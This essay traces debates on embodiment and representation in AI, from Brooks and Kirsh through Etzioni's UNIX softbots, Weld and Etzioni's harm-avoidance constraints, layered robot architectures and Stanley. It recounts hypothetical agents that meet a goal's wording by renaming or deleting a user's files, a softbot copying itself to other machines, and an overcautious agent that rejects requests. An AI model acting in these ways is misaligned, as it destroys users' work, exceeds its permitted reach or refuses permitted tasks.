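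Brooks's position was also inconsistent. His strongest complaint against symbolic AI was that its researchers worked on reasoning and trusted that somebody would deliver the vision system later, yet he trusted in the same way that language and reasoning would come later. He came close to saying so in 1990, when he wrote that both schools relied on hope. Symbolic AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings and hoped to make it robust, while his own school had shown robust behavior in messy settings and hoped to make it sophisticated. He even remarked that the two looked "somewhat complementary", but he did not pursue the idea.

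Kirsh's case also has weaknesses. Several of his arguments rest on the difficulty of seeing how a network of simple modules could do something, which may only reflect what people had tried by 1988. The example of sentence-making shows that human brains handle concepts quickly, but it doesn't show that a robot with a symbolic planner could, and Shakey's record suggested that it could not. Kirsh also did not vindicate symbolic AI. He allowed that a kind of system neither school was building might have concepts, in his sense, without passing anything like words or symbols around inside it, as long as it could systematically apply what it knew about one thing to another.

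Kirsh and Brooks disagreed about whether direct responses to the world could be extended to cover all of intelligence, and on balance Kirsh was right that they could not. Brooks was right that his opponents had underestimated sensing and movement. But their disagreement was about representation. Kirsh never denied that an intelligent system should have a body, and the machine he wanted to improve was a household robot that could make a snack. Neither considered a system with plenty of concepts and no body, so they barely addressed the physical grounding hypothesis.

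## Software robots: the reply that agents need no body

Brooks and Kirsh both assumed that a complete agent in the real world would be a robot, but Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did not. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepts for the sake of argument that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but points out that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. He was answering two of Brooks's papers from 1991, *Intelligence Without Representation* and *Intelligence Without Reason*. Brooks had named situatedness and embodiment as the cornerstones of his approach in the second paper.

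Etzioni concluded that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research". He thought that mobile robots drew the field towards problems of seeing and moving and away from older questions such as how to plan. He proposed building softbots, or software robots, whose sensors and effectors are computer commands. Softbots were cheap, needed little special expertise and made experiments easy to repeat. Unlike a simulated room, an operating system was built for other purposes, so researchers did not choose its difficulties.

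His claim was about where researchers should work, which is narrower than a claim about what intelligence requires. Someone could agree that operating systems are a good place for research and still believe, as Brooks did, that a system needs a body to become intelligent. But a softbot that pursued goals persistently and flexibly would show that agency does not need a body.

A softbot doesn't have to pick objects out of a cluttered scene, because a command that lists files returns a tidy set of names. Etzioni counted this as an advantage, though Brooks might have objected that it avoids the hard part. Brooks had complained about a kind of cheating in which a researcher reduced a physical scene to a few convenient symbols, as in the exercise with the monkey and the bananas. A softbot's designer doesn't do this, because a file system already consists of symbols, and every human user sees it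 in the same form.

### How the softbots worked

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a softbot named Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. It worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Its effectors were commands that made changes, such as renaming or compressing a file, and its sensors were commands that reported information, such as the names of the files in a directory. A user could ask it to display any new bulletin-board message containing the word "bicycle", or to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that had been unchanged for more than a week.

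The builders contrasted Rodney with a "Brooksian Creature", which in their view merely followed instincts its programmer had put in. Rodney accepted explicit goals and worked out how to achieve them. A goal manager received the user's requests and passed them to a planner, a model manager stored what the program had recorded about its environment, and an executor issued commands and interpreted the replies. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) cites Etzioni's softbots to show that situatedness and embodiment are not distinctive of Brooks's approach, but it also describes softbots as lacking models and central control, although Rodney had both. Etzioni kept Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments and combined it with the symbolic planning that Brooks rejected.

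The planner could not work quite as Shakey's had, because no program can know the name of every file on every connected machine, and other users constantly rename and delete files. Rodney therefore marked each statement as true, false or unknown. Its descriptions of commands also separated effects that change the world from effects that only provide information. For example, the description of the command that counts the characters in a file held a placeholder for the number, which the planner could fill in only after running the command.

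A planner with incomplete information can prepare for every contingency, make assumptions and replan if they prove false, or gather information as it goes. Rodney's builders chose the last option. In each round, the planner could either carry out a step of its unfinished plan or pick a goal it had not yet dealt with. It then looked for an action that would achieve the goal, or checked whether the goal was already true. If a step failed or no option remained, the planner returned to its most recent choice and tried an alternative. The planning method they had started from was guaranteed to find a plan if one existed, but the builders acknowledged that executing steps before the plan was complete removed this guarantee.

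The team also found that a planner could satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Told to find a file named "core-dump", Rodney might have renamed the user's paper to "core-dump" so that such a file existed. If the user then asked it to delete the core dump, the paper would be lost. The team therefore distinguished goals that the planner could achieve by any means from "find-out" goals, where it had to discover whether something was true without changing it. A third kind, "hands-off", prohibited any change to a stated fact and could stop Rodney from deleting any files.

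The Internet Softbot extended the method to other people's computers. According to *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), its effectors included ftp, for transferring files between machines; telnet, for logging in to a remote machine; email; and many file commands. Its sensors included archie, gopher and netfind, early services for finding files, documents and people's addresses.

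The main example is a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). Even if the softbot had a record of only one Mitchell there, it could not conclude that there were no others. It therefore ran a command that listed every Mitchell at the university, recorded that its list was now complete, and asked the user to choose if there were several. If the user had left out the university, the softbot would have estimated how much work it would take to search the whole Internet and asked for a workplace, a city or a field of interest instead. It then had to find Mitchell's address. The netfind service required the person's institution, so if the softbot didn't know it, it could search bibliographic databases for a technical report that gave it.

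By the behavioral definitions of agency, the softbot was a clear advance on Herbert, the can-collecting robot, which had almost no choice in how to do its task. If the softbot could not find a graduate student's telephone number, it would identify the student's office-mates and look up their numbers, because it had a rule that office-mates share a telephone. It was also far easier to copy than a physical robot. Etzioni and his colleagues noted in the UNIX report that a softbot could log in to another machine, copy itself there and start the copy running.

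### Brooks's side

Brooks mostly left softbots out of his subject. When asked to define "robot" in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview from the years when he was building the humanoid robot Cog, he said he meant "a physical robot made of metal, not a soft-bot". His definition leaves open whether a softbot can be an agent.

Decades later, Brooks still insisted that machines would not become truly intelligent agents without physically engaging with the world, according to MIT Technology Review's profile *Rodney Brooks*. He makes a related complaint about language models in Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, saying they "don't know what's true" and need grounding in reality.

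The grounding objection is weaker against softbots than against a program that answers questions about chairs. A file name in a softbot's planner referred to something outside the planner, which the softbot could open, move, delete and check again. Its actions changed what it sensed, which is half of what Brooks meant by embodiment. Such a system may not understand what a budget memo is for, and Brooks could fairly say that this limits its intelligence, but the softbot could still send the memo to the wrong person.

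### Constraints against harm

Etzioni and his colleague Daniel Weld soon turned to the damage that softbots might do. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. They remarked that "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title. They opened with two examples, a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents to do it.

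In both examples the agent achieves its goal. Guaranteeing that a plan will work therefore does not make it safe, because many plans may work and their side effects differ. One remedy would be to give the agent a numerical score for every state of the world, but then it might have to examine every possible plan to find the best. Another would be to make it prove that each action was harmless, which would take far too much computation. Weld and Etzioni instead looked for simple constraints that an ordinary planner could check as it worked.

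The stronger of their two constraints is written dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a statement that the agent must not make false. *C* can contain variables, such as *f* for any file. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *Wⱼ* the state after the *j*th of its *n* actions. Let *Cθ* be the statement with particular objects in place of the variables. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every choice of objects *θ*:

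if *Cθ* is true in *W*₀, then *Cθ* is true in *Wⱼ*.

To protect files that have no backup, Weld and Etzioni let *C* be "*f* is on the backup tape, or *f* exists as a file". Suppose that the softbot considers deleting three files:

| File | *C* at the start | *C* after deletion | May the softbot delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper with no copy on tape | True, because the file exists | False | No |
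| An old report with a copy on tape | True | True, because of the copy | Yes |
| A scratch file that the softbot created during the task | False, because the file did not exist yet | False | Yes |

Because the comparison is always with the start, the agent must avoid causing new violations but need not repair old ones. If the rule is that all of Gore's files must be unreadable to others, and one is already readable, the agent may leave it alone. No set of these constraints can be contradictory either, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. With ordinary rules about what must be true, no general procedure can check every set for contradictions.

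Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. For deleting the paper, the answer is "if the paper is not on tape". The planner then has four possible responses:

- It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. This covers the scratch file, which did not exist then either.
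- It can confront the threat if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by adding the goal that the condition be false. For instance, renaming a file destroys another file only if that one already has the new name, so the planner can require that no file has it.
- It can evade the threat by making sure that the constraint still holds afterwards for some other reason.
- It can refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

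The planner cannot disavow the deletion of the paper, because the paper existed at the start. It cannot confront the threat either, because deletion removes a file under all conditions. It can evade the threat by copying the paper to tape first, or it can leave the paper alone and look for another way to free space. If the only way to get disk use below 90% is to delete valuable files that it cannot back up, the agent must refuse the user's request. The check takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

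The weaker constraint, restore(*C*), applies only when the agent has finished. If *Cθ* was true at the start, it must be true at the end unless the user's goal requires it to be false. For example, a softbot can uncompress mail files to search them as long as it compresses them again. Weld and Etzioni ranked "dont-disturb" above the user's orders and "restore" below them, so an order can override the duty to restore files but not the ban on destroying protected ones.

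To apply the weaker constraint, the planner first finds a safe way to achieve the goal and then adds steps to clean up. Weld and Etzioni admitted that this could fail when two actions would each achieve the goal but one makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, because the planner may choose that action before it plans the cleanup. They had not met this problem in the cases they studied, and suggested this was because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible.

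### Reactive agents and the missing assumptions

Weld and Etzioni expected an objection from researchers who, like Brooks, built agents that respond directly to their surroundings. These researchers might propose making an agent safe by carefully engineering its interactions with the environment. Weld and Etzioni replied that an engineer would have to repeat this work for each of the many goals a general-purpose agent should handle. Users also disagree about what counts as harm, so the engineer would have to repeat it for each user too. Ten users and fifty kinds of task could require 500 separate designs, whereas ten lists of constraints, one per user, might be enough.

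This is a good argument about general-purpose agents, and the robots of the time support it. Herbert's rules for getting home, for example, suited only particular offices and a single task. The argument is much weaker for a machine that does one job in a place its makers understand, because an engineer may be able to check nearly everything it can do. Flexibility makes case-by-case engineering hopeless, whether or not the agent has a body.

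Their own method had a more serious difficulty. It assumed that the agent had complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changed the world, and that every action had fully predictable effects. Someone also had to list every fact that each action could change. Rodney's builders designed it for an environment where the first two assumptions were false.

The disk example shows how the constraints can fail when these assumptions do not hold. If the softbot's records wrongly show a copy of the paper on tape, the planner will delete the paper and find no violation. The constraint also does not protect a file that another user creates after the softbot has received its order, because *C* was false of that file at the start. Weld and Etzioni knew that the assumptions were a problem and ended by asking how to weaken them. They called the paper a "call to arms", and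 in their article on the Internet Softbot, also from 1994, they described these safety ideas as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented".

Asimov's clause about inaction gave Weld and Etzioni even more trouble. They considered agents that would also prevent people from harming themselves, much as a computer requires confirmation before deleting all of a user's files. But an agent that doesn't know what a person is trying to do might undo useful work, or tidy up before the person had finished. It might also reject requests and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

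### What became of softbots

The Internet Softbot remained a limited prototype. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, report that it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed restarting, and that it depended on many hand-written rules to guide its search for plans. About 30% of its code described commands and services and gave background facts about people and machines. Somebody had to write a logical description of each new Internet service before the softbot could use it.

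They predicted that within two years "automated information brokers" would choose among the existing web search indexes and filter the results, and said that their university was developing one. By 1996 the project had moved to the web, and *Moving up the Information Food Chain* (Etzioni, 1996) was about deploying softbots there. These softbots had a narrower job than the assistant described in 1995, which was compared to a hotel concierge who would take any reasonable request and decide how to carry it out.

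Etzioni was right about the environment. Today's language-model agents issue commands, read and change files and use network services, so they fit the 1994 definition of a softbot almost exactly. The UNIX report also identified a major obstacle, which was that much of the information a softbot needed was in ordinary language, such as manual pages. Its builders wrote that a softbot therefore needed strong language abilities, which theirs lacked.

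He and his colleagues were wrong about the method. They expected progress to come from better planning algorithms, with machine learning supplying search rules and adapting the agent to its user. Language models instead learned from huge amounts of text, which gave them much of the knowledge about commands and services that the Washington group had been writing out by hand. The softbots therefore support the claim that an agent can do without a body, but not the claim that scaling is enough, since nobody had scaled such a system.

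Weld and Etzioni also identified a way agents can do harm, by destroying something valuable while obeying an order. This covers only part of dangerous agency, because the goal in their examples is always the user's own. In 1995 they stated the concern more broadly, writing that "a powerful software agent is more dangerous than desirable" without some guarantee that it respects its owner's goals and interests.

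Weld and Etzioni's safety technique depended on the paradigm they expected to succeed. The planner could check an action for harm because a programmer had listed all its effects in the same logical language as the constraints. A language model has no such list, so developers cannot get the guarantee Weld and Etzioni wanted by inspecting its plan, though they can still block particular commands or require a backup before a deletion.

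## How robot builders settled the dispute

While Etzioni's group moved to the web, other researchers continued building robots and, over about fifteen years, settled most of the dispute in practice, though neither side won. Builders kept Brooks's fast links between sensing and movement but put memory and planning back on top of them. They also began letting programs learn some of the parts that people had written by hand.

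### Why subsumption stopped growing

Brooks's robots were impressive at first. Gat, who worked on rival designs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recalls them "zipping around the lab" while older robots were still computing their plans. But Gat wrote in 1998 that no subsumption robot had since matched Herbert, the can collector, which was the most capable of them. He suspected that the architecture had a "capability ceiling".

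Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone had described a likely cause in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), which Gat quotes at length. They complained mainly that the layers are not really separate. In Allen, for example, whoever designs the Avoid module has to know what Runaway sends to the steering module and when it is safe to block that signal. Hartley and Pipitone found that even a small change to a low-level behavior, or to the vehicle itself, could force them to redesign the whole controller. This makes it hard to follow Brooks's rule that a builder finishes a layer and never touches it again.

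The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as behaviors are added. Three behaviors form 3 pairs that could interfere with each other, a dozen form 66, and forty, roughly the number Herbert had, form 780. Most pairs cause no problem, but the designer has to find out which ones do. In 1990, Brooks himself listed coordinating more than about a dozen behaviors as an unsolved problem.

Hartley and Pipitone also questioned the ranking of layers, which was subsumption's only way to combine behaviors. They thought that calling one behavior higher than another was sometimes artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes override the higher.

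Memory was another weakness. Hartley and Pipitone rarely found it useful to coordinate behaviors through their effects on the world, as Herbert did, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. A robot standing in a corridor with an empty hand may be about to look for a can or may have just delivered one, and its sensor readings are the same in both cases. Herbert only had to sense whether its hand was full. In a longer task, a robot can rarely sense how far it has got.

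In a simpler case from Gat, a smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that relies on the world as its own model may then drive into the wall, but one that remembers seeing the wall a moment ago can conclude that it is probably still there.

Finally, people had to design every behavior. *Semisentient Robots* (Seabra Lopes and Connell, 2001) reports that this took considerable engineering effort, partly because behaviors interacted unexpectedly as systems grew. It adds that giving such a robot a new goal was difficult because "there is no centralized 'it' to give the commands to". Jonathan Connell made this criticism after building Herbert and taking the method as far as anyone had.

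Some researchers tried to fix subsumption without abandoning it. Chalfant (1994), in *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, gave each behavior a predictor of cause and effect, so the robot could test alternative plans on simulated sensor readings. This put a partial model of the world back into the robot, spread across its behaviors.

The evidence for a ceiling is not conclusive. Gat inferred it from the lack of a successor to Herbert, but the most experienced team was no longer trying to build one, because Brooks had turned to the humanoid robot Cog. Still, the explanation for the ceiling fits what Kirsh had predicted from general principles, and it came from people who had used the architecture.

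### Three layers

A better design began with simple robots. Tooth, completed in 1989, measured 30 by 20 centimeters and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. A year later Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Gat reports that both ran dozens of trials without failing, though he concedes that Herbert's task was much harder. Their control programs also had layers, but the higher layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding their results. But nobody could give the robots a different task without rewriting the program.

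At least three groups, led by Connell, Gat and Peter Bonasso, then arrived at much the same remedy at about the same time. They put a slow planner at the top, quick reactions at the bottom and a sequencer between them to carry out routine procedures. James Firby had been the first to describe such a design, in his 1989 thesis.

Gat explains the number of layers by what a program has to remember. The bottom layer stores almost nothing, and what it stores soon expires, so an error in it cannot mislead the robot for long. The sequencer remembers the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. The planner makes predictions about the future. This design limits the danger that led Brooks to avoid stored information, because each kind of information goes to a layer that can handle its errors.

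*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes a version called 3T and illustrates it with a robot that maintains a space station. One morning the robot is charging at its dock. It has routine work to do, and a human supervisor adds some repairs.

The planner combines these goals into a plan for the day. At one site, the plan has four steps: go to the camera site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach. The planner accounts for deadlines, resources and which arm to use, but not how to move the arm.

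The sequencer then looks up each step in a library of routines. A routine contains a test for success and one or more methods, each suited to particular circumstances. In the example routine for attaching to a spacecraft, if the hull contains iron, the robot approaches and holds on magnetically. Otherwise, it approaches and grips. Either way, the sequencer waits for a report that the robot has docked.

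To carry out a method, the sequencer switches on a set of skills in the bottom layer. Each skill is a small program that keeps recalculating its output from its latest input. To grasp a handle, for instance, one skill tracks the handle in the camera image, another moves the hand towards it, and a third closes the gripper on contact. Skills can pass whole images to one another, but they send the sequencer only signals that an event has occurred, such as the docking arm coming close enough to the site. The sequencer then ends the routine, and the planner moves on to the next step.

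The advantage of this division is clearest when something breaks. Suppose that the point where the robot should attach is faulty:

| Layer | Usual time per cycle | What it does about the faulty point |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Milliseconds | Try to attach, without success |
| Sequencer | Tenths of a second | Chooses another point from a list and sends the robot there |
| Planner | Seconds to tens of seconds | Adjusts the schedule, and cancels the next move if the new point also suits the next job |

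If one arm fails, the sequencer can use the other, and the planner changes its later assignments. After worse failures, the planner abandons the site. After enough of those, it abandons the whole plan and sends the robot back to its dock.

The system first ran in simulation, where users could introduce faults while the robot worked. The team then moved the planner and the routines, almost unchanged, to a real pair of arms in front of a section of a mock space station. Within two weeks, two people had the routines controlling the arms. Within a month, the equipment was replacing components by itself, where previously people had operated it remotely.

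Bonasso and colleagues, including Gat, were reporting on their own design, so these are not independent tests. But the range of robots is persuasive. One of them, Chip, did the sort of job Herbert was meant for, finding trash on the floor and putting it in a bin. Over many trials it collected hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours without difficulty. Another robot searched for people wearing shirts of particular colors, for thirty or forty minutes at a time, and avoided places where it had already looked.

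Neither of these robots used the planner. Their success suggests that Herbert had mainly lacked a memory of its task and a way to recover from mistakes, both of which a sequencer can supply. A robot needed planning when it had to arrange familiar routines in a new order or divide up time and equipment. Kirsh had argued that a robot needs concepts for such tasks, and Bonasso and colleagues likewise called Brooks's position on plans and abstraction "too extreme".

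Brooks's side could still take some credit. At a 1993 robot contest, a three-layer robot called Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map of the maze but did not know where it was on the map. Its bottom layer followed walls, its sequencer recorded the turns, and its planner compared them with the map until only one place matched. Alfred was the only robot to finish, although a person had to tell it when the coffeepot was near, because it could not detect one. Gat called its planner "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI, since it simply tried every possibility. Planning was easy because the lower layers had reduced the real maze to a short list of walls and turns.

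He concluded that the field had long been wrong to assume planning was sufficient for intelligent behavior, but that this did not show that planning was unnecessary. In 2001, Seabra Lopes and Connell described layered control as popular, but judged that attempts to combine the two traditions had had limited success, because the robots still seemed to lack the flexibility to reason about new situations.

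### How maps returned

Alfred started with a correct map. Another 3T robot navigated office corridors using bar-coded tags, a small return to the artificial setting that SRI had built for Shakey. To work in ordinary buildings, a robot had to find its position from unreliable sensors, and preferably make the map as well.

Brooks had objected that errors would build up in such a map, and the solution that prevailed was to record the uncertainty in the map itself. Thrun (2000) conjectured in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* that a robot that represents its own uncertainty and acts accordingly will do better than one that does not. Such a robot gives every possible position a probability and updates the probabilities with each movement and sensor reading.

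As an invented example, suppose a corridor runs in a loop past five positions, with doors at 1, 2 and 4. The robot has this map but has no idea where it is, so each position starts with a probability of 0.2. Its sensor is imperfect. It reports a door 80% of the time when there is one, and 10% of the time when there is only wall. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a position *x* after a reading *z*:

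P(*x* given *z*) = P(*z* given *x*) × P(*x*) / P(*z*)

The sensor reports a door. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each position with a door and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for each position without one. P(*z*) is the sum of the numerators over all five positions, 0.52. The probability of each position with a door therefore rises to 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31, and the probability of each of the other two falls to about 0.04.

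The robot now moves forward one position and shifts each probability to the next position. The sensor reports a door again, and the robot repeats the calculation.

| Position | Door? | At the start | After the first report | After moving | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 3 | No | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
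| 4 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | No | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Position 2 is now by far the most likely, because it is the only place where the robot would pass two doors in a row. A single reading could not have shown this. The other positions keep some probability, so if the sensor was wrong, later readings can correct the mistake. A real robot also slips and turns imprecisely, so its program spreads the probabilities out a little after each movement.

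Robots can make maps in a similar way. Moravec, the Cart's builder, divided the floor into a grid and used sonar readings to estimate whether each cell was occupied. Seabra Lopes and Connell describe how Sebastian Thrun developed this into a system that builds a map and estimates the robot's position. Doing both together is difficult because a robot that is wrong about its position will put walls in the wrong place.

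The maps that came back into use were therefore closer to those Brooks himself had planned in February 1985 and soon abandoned than to Shakey's list of statements, each of which the planner had to treat as true. Toto had a map too, but the probabilistic approach gave robots a systematic way to judge how much to trust a map.

### Learning to drive

Navlab, a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, combined a learned driver with a symbolic planner. In one version, a neural network learned to steer by matching camera images of the road with what a human driver did, so nobody had to write rules for recognizing a road. But its builders noted that the networks could not plan a left turn to reach a goal, or detect that a different network should take over after a turn from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road. Navlab therefore also had a map and a navigator, which took control from the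 network at such points.

*Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) reports that Navlab's developers had earlier built robots that were much like Brooks's and could make their way around laboratories and classrooms. The robots' hand-built indoor behavior failed badly outdoors, and the team had to rethink every aspect of the task.

The most famous test of learned and probabilistic methods was a desert race run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The agency offered $2 million for a vehicle that could drive itself over 132 miles of unrehearsed terrain in less than ten hours. Thrun recalls in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* that the best robot of 2004 covered only 7.3 miles. In October 2005 Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Thrun's team at Stanford, won in under seven hours, averaging about 19 miles per hour.

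Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, write that Stanley's software relied mainly on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. Lasers on the roof measured the ground near the vehicle, and a program estimated which parts were safe to drive on. The camera could see farther but could not measure the ground directly, so another program learned what the safe ground looked like and searched for the same appearance farther ahead. It kept learning as Stanley drove, so it could adjust when the road changed color. Stanley then chose a path around the obstacles on its map.

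Stanley sensed, modeled, planned and acted, and it did so faster than Brooks's criticism of Shakey would have led most people to expect. But Stanley's model was less open to his objections than Shakey's, since it covered only the nearby ground and new readings constantly replaced it. Stanley's success therefore counts against the claim that fast robots must do without models, but not against his advice to sense often.

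Stanley also needed little of the long-range planning that symbolic AI had emphasized. The organizers gave each team a file of 2,935 waypoints, about 70 meters apart on average, with a corridor between 3 and 30 meters wide and speed limits from 5 to 50 miles per hour. Thrun and colleagues therefore describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed. In the Urban Challenge two years later, robots faced other traffic and had to choose their routes. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior came second.

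By the behavioral definitions of agency, Stanley was persistent and steered flexibly, but people had chosen nearly all of its route, so it had little choice of means despite its great skill in moving. The result therefore does not support Brooks's expectation that higher abilities would be rather simple once a machine could sense and move well. However, Stanley is only one robot, and its builders were not trying to develop those abilities.

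### What survived in cleaning robots

Behavior-based control did best in products with one simple job. In 1990 Brooks founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had worked on Tooth. The company released the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002. Early models had no map of the home. They moved in spirals, followed walls, turned away when their bumpers touched something and backed off from stairs. Given enough time, a Roomba covered most of a room, but it went over some places many times and could not detect which ones it had missed.

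The method suited floor cleaning, which, like Kirsh's jigsaw puzzle, is largely situation-determined. Dirt does not move much, a missed patch can wait until the next day, and a light collision does no harm. The robot also had to be cheap, which favored simple sensors and a small processor.

iRobot added mapping when customers wanted more from its robots. The Roomba 980, introduced in 2015, used a camera to build a map and track its own position, so it could clean in straight rows and, after recharging, continue where it had stopped. The Roomba i7, released in 2018, could store a home's floor plan, and its owner could name the rooms and send it to clean the kitchen. Seabra Lopes and Connell had used almost the same example in 2001. They pointed out that a manufacturer cannot program the name of a particular room into a robot at the factory, but an owner could stand in the room and say "This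 is the kitchen".

The bumpers and stair sensors remained, because a map does not show a shoe just left on the floor. A company Brooks helped found ended up with the same mixed design as the research robots, with quick reactions at the lower level and a map at the higher level. Commercial success shows that his methods were useful for cheap machines in cluttered homes. Because a vacuum cleaner does not need to reason, that success is weak evidence about whether his methods could have led to human-level intelligence.

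### Were the robots symbolic after all?

As builders combined the two approaches, theorists argued over what to call the results. Vera and Herbert Simon tried to claim the new robots for symbolic AI. Simon had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Allen Newell. He and Vera argued in their paper that situated systems, including Brooks's robots, are symbolic systems, and that some symbolic systems are situated.

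Vera and Simon supported the claim about symbolic systems with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves the puzzle by keeping a list of goals in memory. It never needs to check the pegs, and it cannot recover if somebody else moves a disk.

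Another program checks the pegs before every move and finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg. If other disks are in the way, it makes moving the largest of these its new goal, and it repeats this step until it reaches a disk it can move. It keeps no list of goals, and it can carry on after an interruption or after someone has rearranged the disks. Yet it consists of ordinary symbolic rules. Vera and Simon add that people new to the puzzle often work this way and tend to plan more with practice.

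This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a symbolic program cannot respond directly to its surroundings, but it does not show that Brooks's robots were symbolic. To argue that they were, Vera and Simon defined a symbol broadly as any pattern that a system can compare with others and that designates something. They counted the robots' sonar readings and motor commands as symbols and called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They were even willing to count the activation of a neuron as a symbol.

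Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, objected that this definition puts vending machines, cats and people in the same category and so explains very little. He accepted that researchers can model any behavior with symbols. But a scientist may read DNA as a code although the organism carrying it does not interpret it. Similarly, an engineer may read a signal inside Allen as "wall ahead" although the robot does not read it. Clancey wanted to keep the word "symbol" for representations that an agent itself makes and interprets, such as a drawing or a written plan.

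Dean Pomerleau, who had developed Navlab's neural network, objected too. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) wrote that Vera and Simon had tried to force the network into their "already bulging symbolist tent" and had burst the seams of the hypothesis. They argued, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, that if every signal counts as a symbol, anyone who is not "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" must accept that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, because such systems can compute whatever any computer can.

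The critics were right. Newell and Simon had stressed that their hypothesis could be false, but under the broader definition it is hard to think of a robot that could count against it. Allen is also a doubtful example of a symbol system by Vera and Simon's own standard, which requires a memory that retains symbols. They describe Brooks's robots as discarding information once they have acted on it.

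They had a stronger case when they predicted that control without plans or a central representation might be enough for insect-like robots but might not be for harder problems. Their example was a chimpanzee that somebody carries to a hiding place for food in a familiar area. It later takes the most direct route there, whatever route the person took, so it must have information about the area that it can use in a new way. The history of robots since then supports this prediction, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines a symbol.

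Brooks's 1991 statement that critics had misread him on representation is mostly fair, though it might look like redefinition too. Even *Intelligence Without Representation* limited its main claim to "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". Brooks allowed representations that are "partial models of the world", which would cover much of what Alfred and the later Roombas used. So the two sides had come fairly close to real agreement on maps, even if each described it in its own terms.

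They had not agreed about goals. In the same statement, Brooks repeated that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. The builders of three-layer robots included them because they wanted to give their robots orders. A supervisor could add a repair to 3T's goals, and an engineer could inspect the plan to see what the robot was trying to do. Navlab's steering network had no explicit goals or plan to inspect. It had learned from examples how to keep to a road, and its builders could find out what it would do in a new situation only by testing it. Learning thus brought back the problem Squirt had raised, in which a machine appears to have a goal that nobody can find inside it.

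## How Brooks's forecasts fared, from Cog to 2026

While the builders of three-layer robots returned to maps and planners, Brooks stayed with behavior-based robotics. In 1993, when his best robots still resembled insects, he began work on a humanoid called Cog, which he hoped would gradually learn human-like thought. Cog was the main test of his claim that behavior-based robotics could eventually explain all of intelligence. In 2018 he began publishing predictions with dates attached. These are easier to score than his early arguments, though scoring them is still harder than it looks.

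### Cog

In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Stein proposed a five-year project to build a general-purpose robot with skilled hands, and to understand human cognition by building it. The robot would have moving eyes, hearing, a voice and "the beginnings of language". It would learn to think by using its bodily experiences as a basis for increasingly abstract tasks.

This plan drew on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that thought and language grow out of physical patterns of sensing and moving. English speakers "confront" facts and "view" problems, for example, as if these were objects in front of them. If our concepts come from our bodies, a machine without a similar body may be unable to form them. Joanna Bryson, a member of the team, wrote on *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995) that the group believed nothing could really have human-like intelligence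 without a similar body and similar formative experiences. Her target for Cog was the intelligence of a child at least six months old. *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact* suggests that even language comprehension might come more easily to a being that perceives the physical world as people do.

Brooks and Stein accepted that symbols were useful within limits. They compared them to the ones and zeros of digital electronics, which simplify the voltages in a circuit. When someone flips a switch, the voltage may jump back and forth for a moment, and an engineer who thinks only in ones and zeros cannot fix this. They argued that symbolic AI could likewise describe reasoning once a system had symbols, but could not explain how the system gets symbols from its senses. They remarked in passing that HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was perhaps the most human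 of all imagined robots and "did not even have a body", but they did not treat this as a difficulty for their plan.

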